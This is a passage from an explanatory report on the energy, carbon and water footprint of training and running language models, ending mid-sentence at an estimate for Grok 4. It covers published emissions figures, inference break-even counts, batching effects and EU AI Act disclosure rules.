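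In *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model*, Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré (2026) found a larger hardware share on a newer part of the same supercomputer. Manufacturing, plus small amounts from leaking refrigerant and diesel generators, made up 46% of its yearly footprint. The French grid had become cleaner by then, at 0.022 kg per kWh, and they also counted the storage, power and cooling equipment.

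An inefficient training run can still have a low carbon footprint if the grid is clean, as Lucie 7B shows. Lucie took 574,564 GPU-hours on H100s for 2.3 trillion tokens, about six times as many GPU-hours per token as Olmo 3 7B, which has the same number of parameters and used the same type of GPU. Lucie's share of the supercomputer's electricity works out at about 520 MWh, compared with 304 MWh for pretraining Olmo 3 7B. Yet Lucie's carbon footprint was 21 tonnes including hardware, a fifth of Olmo 3 7B's.

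None of these figures includes development. BLOOM's final run produced 37% of the project's emissions from GPU electricity, and Zhang and colleagues estimated that including experiments and downtime would roughly double OPT's 75 tonnes.

### The estimate of five cars

*Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019) is the source of the best-known figure about AI's carbon footprint. It estimated that one project at Google had emitted 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes) of carbon dioxide equivalent. The paper gives 126,000 pounds for an average car over its lifetime, including fuel. Readers divided the first figure by the second, and "five cars" became a common shorthand for the emissions from training an AI model.

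The project was a neural architecture search, in which a program trains many candidate networks to find a better design. This one tried 15,000 candidates over 979 million training steps and produced a translation model called the Evolved Transformer. Strubell and colleagues had no energy data from Google, so they worked out what the search would have used on ordinary hardware:

1. The large version of the standard Transformer had taken 84 hours for 300,000 steps on eight P100 GPUs. At that speed, 979 million steps would take 274,120 hours.
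2. They measured power while training on their own GPU and estimated 1,515 W for an eight-GPU machine.
3. With the global average PUE of 1.58, the search would use 656 MWh.
4. The average US grid then gave 284 tonnes.

Two years later, Patterson and colleagues, some of whom had run the search, put its emissions at 3.2 tonnes, 88 times lower than the original estimate. Most of the gap arose because the search had not trained the large model. To save time, it had tested candidates at a smaller size, which took 2.3 times less computation per step, and on batches one eighth as large. Together these differences made the original estimate 18.7 times too high, and correcting for them brought it down to 15.2 tonnes.

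The rest came from the equipment. Google used its own AI chips, TPUs, which did 3.3 times as much of this work per unit of energy as the P100s, and ran them in a data centre with a PUE of 1.10. Location made almost no difference, because the Georgia site's grid was about as carbon-intensive as the US average.

Strubell and colleagues' table had a second row for the search, listing 32,623 hours on a single TPU. They left its carbon blank because Google had not published the chip's power draw. Patterson and colleagues used almost exactly the same number of TPU hours, so the large error came from converting the search time to GPU time.

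The 2019 paper's five-car comparison was for the search, not for training a typical model. The row above the search gives 192 pounds (87 kg) for training the large Transformer once. But both rows sit under the heading "Training one model (GPU)", which invited the misreading, and the figure for the search was wrong. In *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) complained that later papers had mistaken the emissions from the search for the emissions from training the model it found. They estimated that training that model emitted 2.4 kg. They called the 2019 paper's error in the search figure understandable, because the details needed to avoid it were scattered through the search paper.

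The correction does not affect Strubell and colleagues' other main example, a language-analysis model they had developed themselves. They counted 4,789 training jobs in its logs and estimated emissions of 78,468 pounds (36 tonnes) for the whole project and 39 pounds for training the model once.

A search can also save more carbon than it emits. Google later used the Evolved Transformer design in Meena, a chatbot, and Patterson and colleagues estimated that this saved 48.5 tonnes of emissions, 15 times what the search produced.

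### Four factors

In 2022, Patterson and colleagues grouped the choices that determine a training run's emissions into four factors and estimated how much a good choice of each could reduce those emissions.

| Factor | Good choice | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Model | An efficient design, such as a mixture of experts | 5–10 times |
| Machine | Processors built for machine learning | 2–5 times |
| Mechanization | A cloud data centre with low overhead | 1.4–2 times |
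| Map | A location with clean electricity | 5–10 times |

The first three choices lower energy use, by up to 100 times if each is at the top of its range. The fourth, a cleaner grid, lowers only the carbon per kilowatt-hour and brings the maximum reduction in emissions to 1,000 times. The paper's worked example starts with a Transformer on a P100 in an average data centre in 2017. By 2021, the Primer design reached the same quality on Google's newest chips with 83 times less energy and 747 times less carbon, so the cleaner grid contributed a factor of nine.

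Parameter count is not one of the four factors. The "model" factor concerns how much computation a design needs for a given quality. One of the main examples is GLaM, a mixture-of-experts model from Google that has seven times as many parameters as GPT-3 but activates at most 95 billion of them per token. It scored higher than GPT-3, used 2.8 times less energy and, on a grid about five times cleaner, emitted 14 times less carbon.

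The 2021 paper has a wider set of examples, with measured energy for the four Google models. GShard-600B and Switch Transformer are mixture-of-experts models.

| Model | Total parameters (billions) | Energy (MWh) | Carbon intensity (kg per kWh) | Carbon (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meena | 2.6 | 232 | 0.415 | 96 |
| T5 | 11 | 86 | 0.545 | 47 |
| GPT-3 | 175 | 1,287 | 0.429 | 552 |
| GShard-600B | 619 | 24 | 0.201 | 4.8 |
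| Switch Transformer | 1,500 | 179 | 0.403 | 72 |

GShard-600B has the second most parameters and the smallest footprint, while Meena has the fewest parameters and the second-largest footprint. The models do different jobs, so the table cannot be used to judge which design is best. Even within one company, the grid's carbon intensity varied by a factor of 2.7 between data centres.

### The plateau forecast

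Based on these savings, Patterson and colleagues predicted that the total carbon footprint of training would level off and then shrink before 2030 if the whole field adopted the four practices. They also reported that machine learning made up 10–15% of Google's energy use in one week of April in each of 2019, 2020 and 2021, although it performed 70–80% of the company's FLOPs.

Machine learning's steady share of Google's energy use is weak evidence of a plateau, because Google's total use grew from 12.2 TWh in 2019 to 15.4 TWh in 2020, according to the two papers. If machine learning kept the same share, its energy use also grew by about a quarter that year.

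The forecast also depends on gains that developers cannot repeat indefinitely. A data centre with a PUE of 1.1 has little overhead left to remove, and a training run already on a nearly carbon-free grid cannot move to a much cleaner one. Only better designs and chips can keep saving energy, and developers can use the saved energy for more training.

Individual footprints have mostly grown since then. Meta's estimate for Llama 3.1 405B is 8,930 tonnes, 16 times the figure for GPT-3. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) estimates GPT-4's footprint at about 15,000 tonnes, which is 27 times GPT-3's and close to an earlier estimate of 12,000 to 15,000. That study had to infer missing values for many models. Its assumptions about where BLOOM was trained and on what electricity led to an estimate of 220 tonnes, compared with 50 to 80 in the published accounts.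 The Allen Institute's whole-project total also rose about fivefold between the earlier OLMo models and Olmo 3.

Some evidence supports the forecast's reasoning. Llama 4 Maverick roughly matched Llama 3.1 405B on MMLU with a fourteenth of the emissions. Better designs can cut the emissions needed for a given quality as quickly as Patterson and colleagues expected, but developers have kept raising the quality they aim for. The forecast concerns the total for all training, and the electricity totals that companies and energy agencies publish are not enough to test it because they combine training with inference and ordinary computing. Evidence from single models and projects suggests that the plateau had not arrived by 2025.

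### Claims of zero emissions

Patterson and colleagues suggested that some companies' net emissions from machine learning could be considered zero, because the companies buy as much renewable energy in a year as they use. Meta makes a similar claim for Llama 4, reporting zero emissions by the market-based method and 1,999 tonnes by the location-based method.

The 2021 paper explains why such a zero can mislead. Under the usual accounting rules, a company can run a data centre on fossil power in Georgia in July and cancel the emissions with clean electricity generated in Montana in November, even though power plants in Georgia still burned the fuel. Google therefore set a stricter goal for 2030, to match its electricity use with carbon-free electricity on the same grid in the same hour.

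A run's reported emissions depend on the accounting rule. Training T5 in Taiwan emitted 47 tonnes based on the local grid's mix. Hourly local matching also gives 47 tonnes, because Google had no clean power to count there, while annual matching gives zero. In Iowa, where Google buys wind power that is also generated at night, hourly matching cut the intensity from 0.478 to 0.080 kg per kWh, leaving about a sixth of the emissions.

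Strubell and colleagues had raised a different objection in 2019. They argued that renewable electricity is limited by the equipment available to produce and store it, so the energy used to train a network might do more good heating a family's home. Patterson and colleagues replied that long-term contracts increase the supply by paying for new wind and solar farms. This is true when a farm would not have existed without the contract, a condition that carbon accountants call additionality, but not when a company buys certificates from a farm that was already running.

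A market-based emissions figure of zero is useless for comparing models, whatever its merits for a company's accounts. Llama 4 Scout and Maverick both have market-based training emissions of zero, although training Scout took about twice as many GPU-hours as training Maverick.

### Water

Location also affects how much water a run uses, because data centres and many power stations evaporate water for cooling. Morrison and colleagues' 2025 study of the earlier OLMo models assumed 1.29 litres per kWh for the Texas site and 3.1 for the Iowa site. The two sites have nearly the same carbon intensity, so the difference in water use would not be visible from carbon emissions alone.

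At those rates, the 157 MWh for OLMo 2 7B in Texas required about 203,000 litres of water, and the 288 MWh for the 13B model in Iowa required about 893,000. The larger model used 1.8 times as much electricity and 4.4 times as much water. If the sites were swapped, the 7B model would use more water than the 13B, about 487,000 litres compared with 372,000.

Water figures also depend on whether they include the water used to generate electricity. Léobet and colleagues report 0.07 litres per kWh on site at Jean Zay, where warm water cools the chips directly, and another 0.86 litres per kWh for generating French electricity. They attribute 76,000 litres of on-site water to Lucie 7B, about 5% of the whole centre's consumption, although Lucie used about 5% of only one part of the machine. At 0.07 litres per kWh, Lucie's roughly 520 MWh would require about 36,000 litres on site, and generating that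 electricity would take about 450,000 more.

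## Energy of small and large models in use

Developers train a model once, but people may send it billions of requests, and each request uses electricity. A model that took little energy to train can therefore have a large footprint over its life, and a training run that uses a lot of energy can save energy overall if the resulting model uses less for each request.

### Break-even counts

A break-even count is the number of requests after which inference has emitted as much carbon as training:

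break-even count = training emissions ÷ emissions per request

Morrison and colleagues (2025) calculated this count for several OLMo and Llama models. They sent each model the same 2,400 prompts from a public collection of chats, using one H100 GPU. Replies averaged about 200 tokens. In one test all the prompts arrived at once, which kept the GPU fully loaded. In the others they arrived at random times, at an average rate of either eight per second or one per second.

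When all the prompts were sent at once, Llama 3.2 1B emitted about 1 gram of carbon dioxide equivalent for the whole set, or 0.0004 grams per request. Meta puts the model's training emissions at 107 tonnes, so emissions from use would equal those from training after 258 billion requests. When the prompts were sent at one per second, each request emitted 0.022 grams, which lowers the number of requests needed to 4.8 billion.

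| Model | Training (tonnes) | kWh for 2,400 prompts, all at once | kWh, 8 per second | kWh, 1 per second | Break-even, all at once (billions) | Break-even, 1 per second (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 107 | 0.003 | 0.036 | 0.160 | 258 | 4.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 420 | 0.011 | 0.051 | 0.333 | 276 | 9.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 62 | 0.034 | 0.060 | 0.401 | 13 | 1.1 |
| OLMo 1B | 10 | 0.004 | 0.038 | 0.165 | 18 | 0.4 |
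| OLMoE | 18 | 0.006 | 0.037 | 0.151 | 22 | 0.9 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 52 | 0.018 | 0.049 | 0.358 | 21 | 1.1 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 101 | 0.033 | 0.057 | 0.386 | 22 | 1.9 |

A model can have a high break-even count because its training emitted a lot of carbon, so a high count does not mean that the model is green. Llama 3.2 1B and OLMo 1B use about the same energy per request, but Llama's count is 14 times as high when the GPU is full, mainly because its training emitted 11 times as much. Adding the roughly 2,460 tonnes from training Llama's two teacher models would raise its count to about 6 trillion.

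Training Llama 3.1 8B emitted 358 tonnes more than training the larger Llama 2 13B. On a fully loaded GPU, the smaller model emits 0.0032 grams less per request, so it needs about 113 billion requests to offset its higher training emissions. At one request per second, it saves more per request and needs only about 38 billion. At either load, the larger model has the smaller lifetime footprint if the number of requests stays below that threshold.

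Whether a model reaches its break-even count depends on who runs it. Morrison and colleagues note that the largest providers generate up to hundreds of billions of tokens a day. At 200 tokens per reply, 100 billion tokens a day is 500 million requests a day. At that rate, Llama 3.2 1B would reach its lower break-even count in ten days and its higher one in about 17 months. Few small models get so many requests, and for a research model with few users, training remains most of the footprint. The true break-even counts are somewhat lower, because the measurements leave out the server's CPUs and memory.

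In company-wide figures, using models takes more energy than training them. Yang and colleagues cite Google's report that inference took 60% of its machine-learning energy between 2019 and 2021. They also cite Meta's split of its AI power capacity, which was 10% for experiments, 20% for training and 70% for inference. Both figures predate ChatGPT. *The Compression Paradox in LLM Inference* (2026) cites a much lower share for inference at Meta, about a third, but this is a share of the total carbon footprint, not of power capacity. For a very popular model, the energy of use can exceed that of training within days. *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) gives a rough estimate that ten days of use took more electricity than the 7,200 MWh attributed to training GPT-4.

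The balance between training and use can differ for carbon and energy. *Toward Sustainable Generative AI* (2025) points out that developers can schedule training for low-carbon hours or move it to a cleaner grid, while most users want an answer immediately. If a developer trains a model on a clean grid and runs it on a dirty one, the model's use will match its training in carbon before it does so in energy.

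### Batching and idle power

For each token of an answer, the GPU has to read the model's active parameters from memory. If 100 requests share a batch, one read serves all of them. A busy GPU also wastes less power sitting idle, so each request uses much less energy than it would on a quiet GPU.

In tests by Morrison and colleagues, Llama 3.2 1B answered 2,400 prompts in 33 seconds when they arrived together and filled the GPU, and in 40 minutes when they arrived one per second and left it nearly idle. The slower run used about 53 times as much energy. Model size had a much smaller effect. Llama 3.1 8B has 6.5 times as many parameters as the 1B model, but it used 3.7 times as much energy on a full GPU, 1.4 times as much at eight requests per second and 2.1 times as much at one. The 1B model on a nearly idle GPU used about 15 times as much energy as the 8B model on a full one.

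Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do the Joules Go?*, measured the energy use of 46 models that generate text, images and video, and found that larger batches could cut energy per token by a factor of three to five. Memory limits batch size. A single H100 GPU running OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B could handle at most 64 requests at a time, while two could handle 2,048 and used less energy in total.

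At small batch sizes, fixed software overhead can hide the effect of model size, much as it did in the smallest BUTTER-E networks. *The Framework Tax* (Fernandez, Kahn and colleagues, 2023) found that neither parameter count nor the amount of arithmetic predicted running time in such cases. Doubling the width of a model's layers could leave the running time unchanged, because the GPU was mostly waiting for the main processor to send it work.

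This matters for small models because many of them run where batching is impossible. Morrison and colleagues give the example of a phone that generates text for its owner. A phone's chip draws far less power than an H100, so the ratios above do not apply, but the phone cannot spread the energy used to read the parameters over many users.

Size has a clearer effect when the GPU is full and the models share a design. Chung and colleagues found that energy per token rose with parameter count among the dense Qwen 3 models. A mixture-of-experts version with 30 billion total and 3 billion active parameters used 3.6 times less energy per token than the dense 32B model. But a version with 235 billion total and 22 billion active parameters used more than the 32B model, because it needed several GPUs to hold its parameters. Total parameter count therefore affects energy in use, though it does not enter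 the simple formula for training compute.

### Long answers and wrong answers

Energy per token is only one part of what a useful answer costs:

energy per correct answer = energy per token × tokens per answer ÷ share of answers that are correct

Small models usually do well on the first factor, and on many tasks the other two barely change. Da Silva Barros and colleagues compared translation models, including one with 738 million parameters and one with 11 billion. The larger used four times as much energy and scored 32.1, against 32.0 for the smaller. They also calculated that using the best-performing model for every task would raise AI's energy use by 111%. *MÖVE* (2026) compares 39 models on German public-sector tasks. In one case, the top model used 27 times as much energy as another for a gain of 0.010 in a score of 0.780.

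However, the number of tokens a model generates can easily affect its energy use more than its size does. Yang and Armour (2026), in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, ran 86 models on seven benchmarks, keeping the GPUs fully loaded. Energy use had a rank correlation of 0.28 to 0.52 with active parameters and 0.70 to 0.79 with the number of tokens generated. Among models that solved more than 80% of AIME problems, the energy per correct answer ranged from 1.5 to 50 Wh, depending on the model and the hardware.

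Much of that spread comes from reasoning. When Yang and Armour switched on the "thinking" mode of models that offer one, energy use rose about 3.7 times on average with the same parameters on the same GPUs. In one comparison, a 30-billion-parameter Granite model in thinking mode scored 77.6 and used 1,307 Wh, while Gemma 4 26B without thinking scored 79.5 and used 49 Wh. Long answers also use more energy per token, because the GPU has to store the growing text of each one and can fit fewer into a batch. Chung and colleagues found that Qwen 3 32B used 95 joules per reply in chat and 2,192 joules when reasoning through problems. The reasoning replies were 11 times as long and used about twice as much energy per token.

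A small model therefore loses its energy advantage if it needs enough extra tokens. *Energy-Aware Routing to Large Reasoning Models* (2026) simulates two invented models. In one case the small model generated 57,855 tokens, 7.4 times as many as the large one's 7,841. The large model used 6.8 times as much energy per token, so the small one used 8% more in total. In another case the small model needed 6.2 times as many tokens and used 27% less energy. Real small models do not always write more, though. *Small Talk, Big Impact* (2026) reports that within the Qwen family, larger models gave longer replies.

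A model also uses energy when it answers wrongly. Farid, Towkee and Nasreen (2026), in *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree*, had five small models decide whether each of 654 videos contained misinformation about mental health. They measured GPU energy and converted it to water at a fixed rate, so both measures rank the models in the same order.

| Model | Energy per answer (Wh) | Correct answers | Energy per correct answer (Wh) | Misinformation videos found (of 113) |
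|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.041 | 58% | 0.071 | 101 |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 0.052 | 76% | 0.068 | 69 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.052 | 71% | 0.073 | 91 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.065 | 83% | 0.078 | 4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.075 | 52% | 0.146 | 109 |

The 2B model used the least energy per answer, but 42% of its answers were wrong, and it used 4% more energy per correct answer than Phi-3-mini. The largest model used the most energy per correct answer, but Farid and colleagues ran it in a compressed form, which makes its energy use hard to compare with the others.

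The ranking also depends on what counts as a useful answer. Qwen2.5 answered "no" to nearly every video, and a program that always did so would be right 83% of the time. The 2B model used the least energy per misinformation video caught, about 0.27 Wh compared with 0.49 Wh for Phi-3-mini. But it also raised more false alarms than any model except the 9B, and someone would have to check them.

Errors matter more when a model works as an agent, carrying out a task in many steps. Siraj and Barbati (2026), in *When Is Smaller Greener?*, calculated the energy per completed task on the assumption that one wrong step spoils the whole attempt:

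energy per completed task = energy per step × number of steps ÷ (share of steps done correctly)^(number of steps)

Suppose a small model gets 95% of steps right and a large one 99%, and the small one uses a tenth of the energy per step. On a 20-step task, the small model succeeds 36% of the time and the large one 82%, so the small model uses about a quarter of the large one's energy per successful task. The two use the same energy per success at about 56 steps, and the large one uses less on longer tasks.

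Siraj and Barbati tested 15 open models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters on one consumer GPU. One task was to keep a running total of a customer's order. Over 20 steps, a 3B model used 0.39 kJ per completed task and the 27B model used 4.2 kJ. Over 100 steps, a 1.7B model used 39 kJ and an 8B model used 10.4 kJ. In a harder task, the models had to issue commands to change a customer's account. Large models became more energy-efficient than small ones at fewer steps in this task, and the 27B model used the least energy beyond about 50 to 60 steps.

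The formula's prediction fell within the margin of error for 72 of the 88 observed crossovers. This is encouraging, but the formula was fitted to the same runs, so this is not yet a real test. Each model attempted each kind of task only 15 times. Real agents sometimes notice and correct a mistake, which would help the less reliable models.

### Estimates for closed models

Outsiders cannot measure the energy use of closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, whose developers do not publish parameter counts. In September 2026 the Sustainable AI Group, which helps companies account for the footprint of the AI they use, released a method called CLEER to estimate these models' energy use. The group measured the power use of more than 20 open models, with 20 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, on different hardware and at different batch sizes. It then matched each closed model to the open models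 with the most similar observed performance and used their measured power to estimate its energy use. Google runs Gemini on its own chips, so the Gemini estimates start from a figure that Google has published.

Estimates of the energy used for the same task differ by a factor of more than 30 between models. Companies' most capable versions use nearly four times as much energy on average as their light ones. Price is a fairly good guide to energy use, but the cheaper model used more energy in about one in five comparisons.

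How people used a model affected energy use more than which version they chose. A typical agent session used 27 times as much energy as a typical chat with the same model. On those averages, an agent session on a light model would use about seven times as much energy as a chat with a top model.

The fourfold gap between versions probably overstates what a light model saves. According to Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard*, the comparisons give every model the same number of tokens. A light model that wrote four times as much, or failed often enough to need four attempts, would save nothing. The default carbon figures are also pessimistic. They assume a data centre that burns gas on site and emits 0.64 kg per kWh, almost twice the figure for Austin Energy, though users can change this assumption.

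### The rebound effect

Even if a small model uses less energy on every task, people may respond by using AI more. The economist William Stanley Jevons argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase the demand for coal. Morrison and colleagues suggest that something similar may be happening with small language models. Lower costs per request have made services cheaper and put models into phones and other devices that had none.

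The saving disappears only if the number of requests grows by at least the factor by which energy per request falls. Based on the Llama figures, replacing the 8B model with the 1B model on a full GPU would save energy unless people sent more than 3.7 times as many requests. On a lightly loaded GPU, a little over twice as many requests would cancel the saving. The 27.8% saving that da Silva Barros and colleagues expect from choosing smaller models assumes that use does not change, and a 39% increase in use would cancel it.

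The evidence that this happens is indirect. Google's electricity use rose from 3.7 TWh in 2013 to 25.3 TWh in 2023, and Meta's from 4.9 TWh in 2018 to 15.0 TWh in 2023, while chips and data centres became more efficient. But use would have grown anyway as the services improved and attracted more customers, and these totals don't show how much of the growth, if any, came from greater efficiency.

The main evidence against a strong rebound often comes from the years 2010 to 2018. Farid and colleagues cite a finding that the world's data centres handled about 550% more computing in 2018 than in 2010 but used only 6% more electricity. Efficiency gains clearly kept electricity use below what the same computing would have needed on old machines. But demand grew about as fast as efficiency, so the rebound would have been nearly complete if cheaper computing had caused all of that growth, and nobody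 knows how much of it cheaper computing caused.

Siraj and Barbati accept that savings per task may not lower total energy use. Hello Future's *New challenges in AI*, from the telecoms company Orange, gives the same warning about small models. This rebound argument applies equally to better chips and fuller batches, so it is not a reason to prefer large models.

### One large model or many small ones

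Defenders of large models argue that one general model, trained once and shared, can replace many small ones that would each need training. The training figures give this some support. Pretraining Olmo 3 32B used 4.7 times as much energy as pretraining the 7B version, so pretraining five separate 7B models would use more energy than pretraining one 32B model that could do all five jobs.

Developers rarely train specialised models from scratch, however. The runs in which Christou and Tsoumakas adapted small models to a single task took roughly 7 kWh each, and pretraining Olmo 3 7B used more energy than 40,000 such runs. This favours sharing a pretrained model, which can itself be small. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) expects the high cost of training to encourage reuse, so that energy in use will probably exceed energy in training. It advises researchers to pick the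 smallest existing model that does their task well.

Large general models are also at a disadvantage in the energy they use after training. *The Compression Paradox in LLM Inference* describes a comparison by Luccioni and colleagues of 88 models on ten tasks, in which models adapted to one task used much less energy than general-purpose ones.

The stronger case for sharing one large model is that it can batch everyone's requests. In tests by Morrison and colleagues, OLMo 2 13B used 0.057 kWh for 2,400 prompts at eight requests per second. Eight specialised 1B models, each on its own GPU and handling one request per second, would use about 0.165 kWh for the same number of prompts, almost three times as much. The comparison changes if the small models share a GPU, since several fit into its memory. A single 1B model handling all eight requests per second used 0.038 kWh, a third less than the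 13B model.

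## What developers are asked to report: size, compute or energy

Few buyers can measure the energy a provider's servers use, so comparisons between models depend mostly on what developers disclose. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires many providers of general-purpose models to record a model's size, training compute and energy use. General-purpose models, such as large language models, can do many different tasks.

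### Annexes XI and XIII

Annex XI of the EU AI Act requires a provider's technical documentation to include the number of parameters, the computation used for training (for example in FLOPs), the training time and the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model". Energy is the Act's measure of environmental impact, and a provider that does not know the energy consumption may estimate it from the computing resources it used.

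The list does not include carbon emissions, water use or the data centre's location. BLOOM's training used about a third more electricity than OPT's but emitted a third as much carbon, so such documentation would have made BLOOM look worse for the climate.

The Commission consults Annex XIII of the Act when it decides whether a model poses systemic risk, meaning that its capabilities or reach could cause harm on a large scale. The annex's first three criteria are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and training compute. The provider can also indicate compute through the cost, duration or energy use of training. This is the reverse of Annex XI, where compute can be used in place of energy use.

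Article 51 adds a presumption that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOPs has high-impact capabilities. By the usual formula, Llama 3.1 405B is above that threshold, at 3.8 × 10²⁵, and Llama 4 Maverick is well below it, at 2.2 × 10²⁴, although they have almost the same number of parameters. Neither the presumption nor these three criteria are meant to measure environmental harm.

### The Code of Practice form

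The Code of Practice is a voluntary set of commitments that providers can sign to show that they comply with the Act. The European Commission (2025) published the code's transparency chapter in July 2025, with a *Model Documentation Form* that turns Annex XI into specific entries and specifies who may see each one. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

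| Entry | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | Two significant figures | A range | A range |
| Training compute | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Nothing |
| Training time | Days, and days of hardware use | A range | Nothing |
| Training energy | MWh, two significant figures | MWh, two significant figures | Nothing |
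| Compute for a benchmark task in use | Two significant figures | Two significant figures | Nothing |

The authorities see the entries meant for them only if the AI Office asks for them, and must then protect trade secrets. Companies that build on a model receive their entries without asking, but from these five they learn only a range for the model's size. The public receives none of the entries. One of the size ranges, 100 billion to 500 billion parameters, includes GPT-3, BLOOM, Llama 4 Scout and Maverick, and Llama 3.1 405B, whose estimated training emissions run from 25 to 8,930 tonnes.

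The AI Office is much better placed to check developers' reports, because it can compare the entries with each other. Dividing Olmo 3 7B's 304 MWh of pretraining energy by its GPU-hours gives about 1.3 kW per H100, including power for the servers and the building. If another provider's entries worked out to 0.3 kW on the same chips, it would have left something out.

The form does not specify a measurement method. Article 53(5) allows the Commission to set one to make the documentation comparable and verifiable. Until it does, each provider describes its own method, in a recommended 100 words. Under the assumptions set out earlier for Olmo 3 7B, a provider could report the same pretraining run as anything from 175 to 409 MWh.

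A provider may also write "N/A" for training energy if it cannot make an estimate because a compute or hardware supplier has withheld critical information, but it should then disclose what kind of information it lacks. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, complained about this exemption to the EU's Ombudsman in October 2025. He argues that it violates the Act's binding text and makes the reporting duty unenforceable (Bertuzzi, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*, 2025). The Commission had told him that it could judge only whether the Code as a whole was adequate, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation* (2026). The Ombudswoman opened an inquiry in February 2026 and asked the Commission to explain that position.

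Lagodinsky's reading seems better. Under Annex XI, a provider that does not know its energy use can already estimate it from its computing resources. A company that rents GPUs knows how many hours it paid for, and the chips' rated power is public. A cloud company might withhold other data, such as its PUE, but that would usually change the estimate by tens of per cent, which is no more than the spread between accepted methods.

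### Development runs, use and enforcement

Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model reaches the market. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that this exclusion remains in the July 2026 text. A model that a developer trains and discards therefore needs no documentation of its own. It is less clear whether its energy belongs in the figure for the released model, because the form requires the "energy used for training" and does not mention experiments. For Olmo 3, the reported figure would be about 1,950 MWh if it covered only the final runs, or about 12,300 MWh if it covered the whole project.

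The Act's phrase "energy consumption of the model" could cover use as well as training, and MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026) describes the duty as covering both. For use, however, the form covers only the number of FLOPs the model needs for a task the provider chooses, such as generating 100,000 tokens on stated hardware. That figure leaves out the number of requests and how full the GPUs are, which alone changed the energy Llama 3.2 1B used by a factor of 53.

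The documentation duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), which followed on 10 August, sets out how it evaluates models and imposes fines. Fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that this year's amendments, which simplified other parts of the Act, left the rules for general-purpose models in place.

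Most models released under free and open-source licences are exempt from the documentation duty unless they pose systemic risk. The exemption would probably cover Olmo 3, whose developers published its energy use anyway.

### Voluntary schemes and a possible label

Voluntary schemes mostly don't use size as a measure. AFNOR, the French standards body, published a specification for frugal AI in 2024 (AFNOR Spec 2314) that covers the whole life cycle, including making the hardware and training and using the model. It also calls for checking whether the task needs AI, as the Indian frugal-AI framework does.

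Hugging Face's AI Energy Score rates models by measured energy use. Each model handles 1,000 requests for a fixed task on the same type of GPU, and earns up to five stars based on how its GPU energy use compares with that of other models on the task. The score excludes training. A 2024 international standard for software in general, ISO/IEC 21031, uses carbon per unit of service, such as a request, and includes a share of the emissions from making the hardware. A 2025 ISO/IEC technical report, TR 20226, covers AI specifically, but technical reports of this kind are descriptive and do not set requirements.

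The EU may add a label of its own. In April and May 2026, the Commission consulted developers and suppliers for a study on measuring AI's energy use in training and operation. According to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*, the Commission will use the answers to develop a measurement framework for the Act and possibly an energy and emissions label. Unlike the documentation form, a label would reach buyers. It would also need a measure of performance, and the consultation asked which indicators would be suitable. The choice matters because models can rank differently on energy per token than on energy per correct answer.

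### What companies disclose

The best survey of actual practice is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have compiled since 2023. It scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies and found an average of 41, down from 58 in 2024. Part of the fall came from making several indicators stricter. But the share of companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% of those approached in 2024 to 30% in 2025 (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

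Companies scored an average of 26% on compute, a group of nine indicators that includes energy, carbon and water. IBM and Writer, which both sell mainly to businesses, scored 100% and were the only two to disclose the compute of the final training run, the compute including experiments, and the energy and water used. Ten companies disclosed nothing about environmental impact: AI21 Labs, Alibaba, Amazon, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. AI21 Labs had published figures for an earlier model in 2024, giving energy use of 570–760 MWh and emissions of 2 to 300 tonnes.

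Several of the same companies also withhold model size. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero on basic information about the model, which includes its size and architecture. Anthropic scored slightly higher, but it does not publish parameter counts either. So OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which have the strongest public models, disclose neither model size nor training energy. Alibaba and DeepSeek publish parameter counts but not training energy.

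The *Meta Transparency Report* that the index's team published lists 7.38 million GPU-hours for Llama 4 and a rated power of 700 W per GPU. Multiplying the two gives about 5,200 MWh, before server and building overhead. The model still received no point for energy, because Meta had reported watts rather than megawatt-hours, and none for compute, because it had not reported FLOPs.

The index's example of a good answer is less informative. It converts 5 × 10²⁵ FLOPs to energy at 3.74 × 10²¹ FLOPs per MWh, a rate an A100 could reach only by running at its peak speed throughout. At that rate, training Llama 2 13B, which Meta did on A100s, would have used 42 MWh. Multiplying GPU-hours by rated power gives 148 MWh. The GPUs probably drew somewhat less than their rated power, but the gap is mostly due to their running at 38% of peak speed. Energy figures derived from FLOPs in this way can therefore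 be several times too low.

### Estimates for Grok 4

Where companies disclose nothing, outsiders estimate. Epoch AI put the training of Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, at 310 GWh, which is about a thousand times the figure for pretraining Olmo 3 7B:

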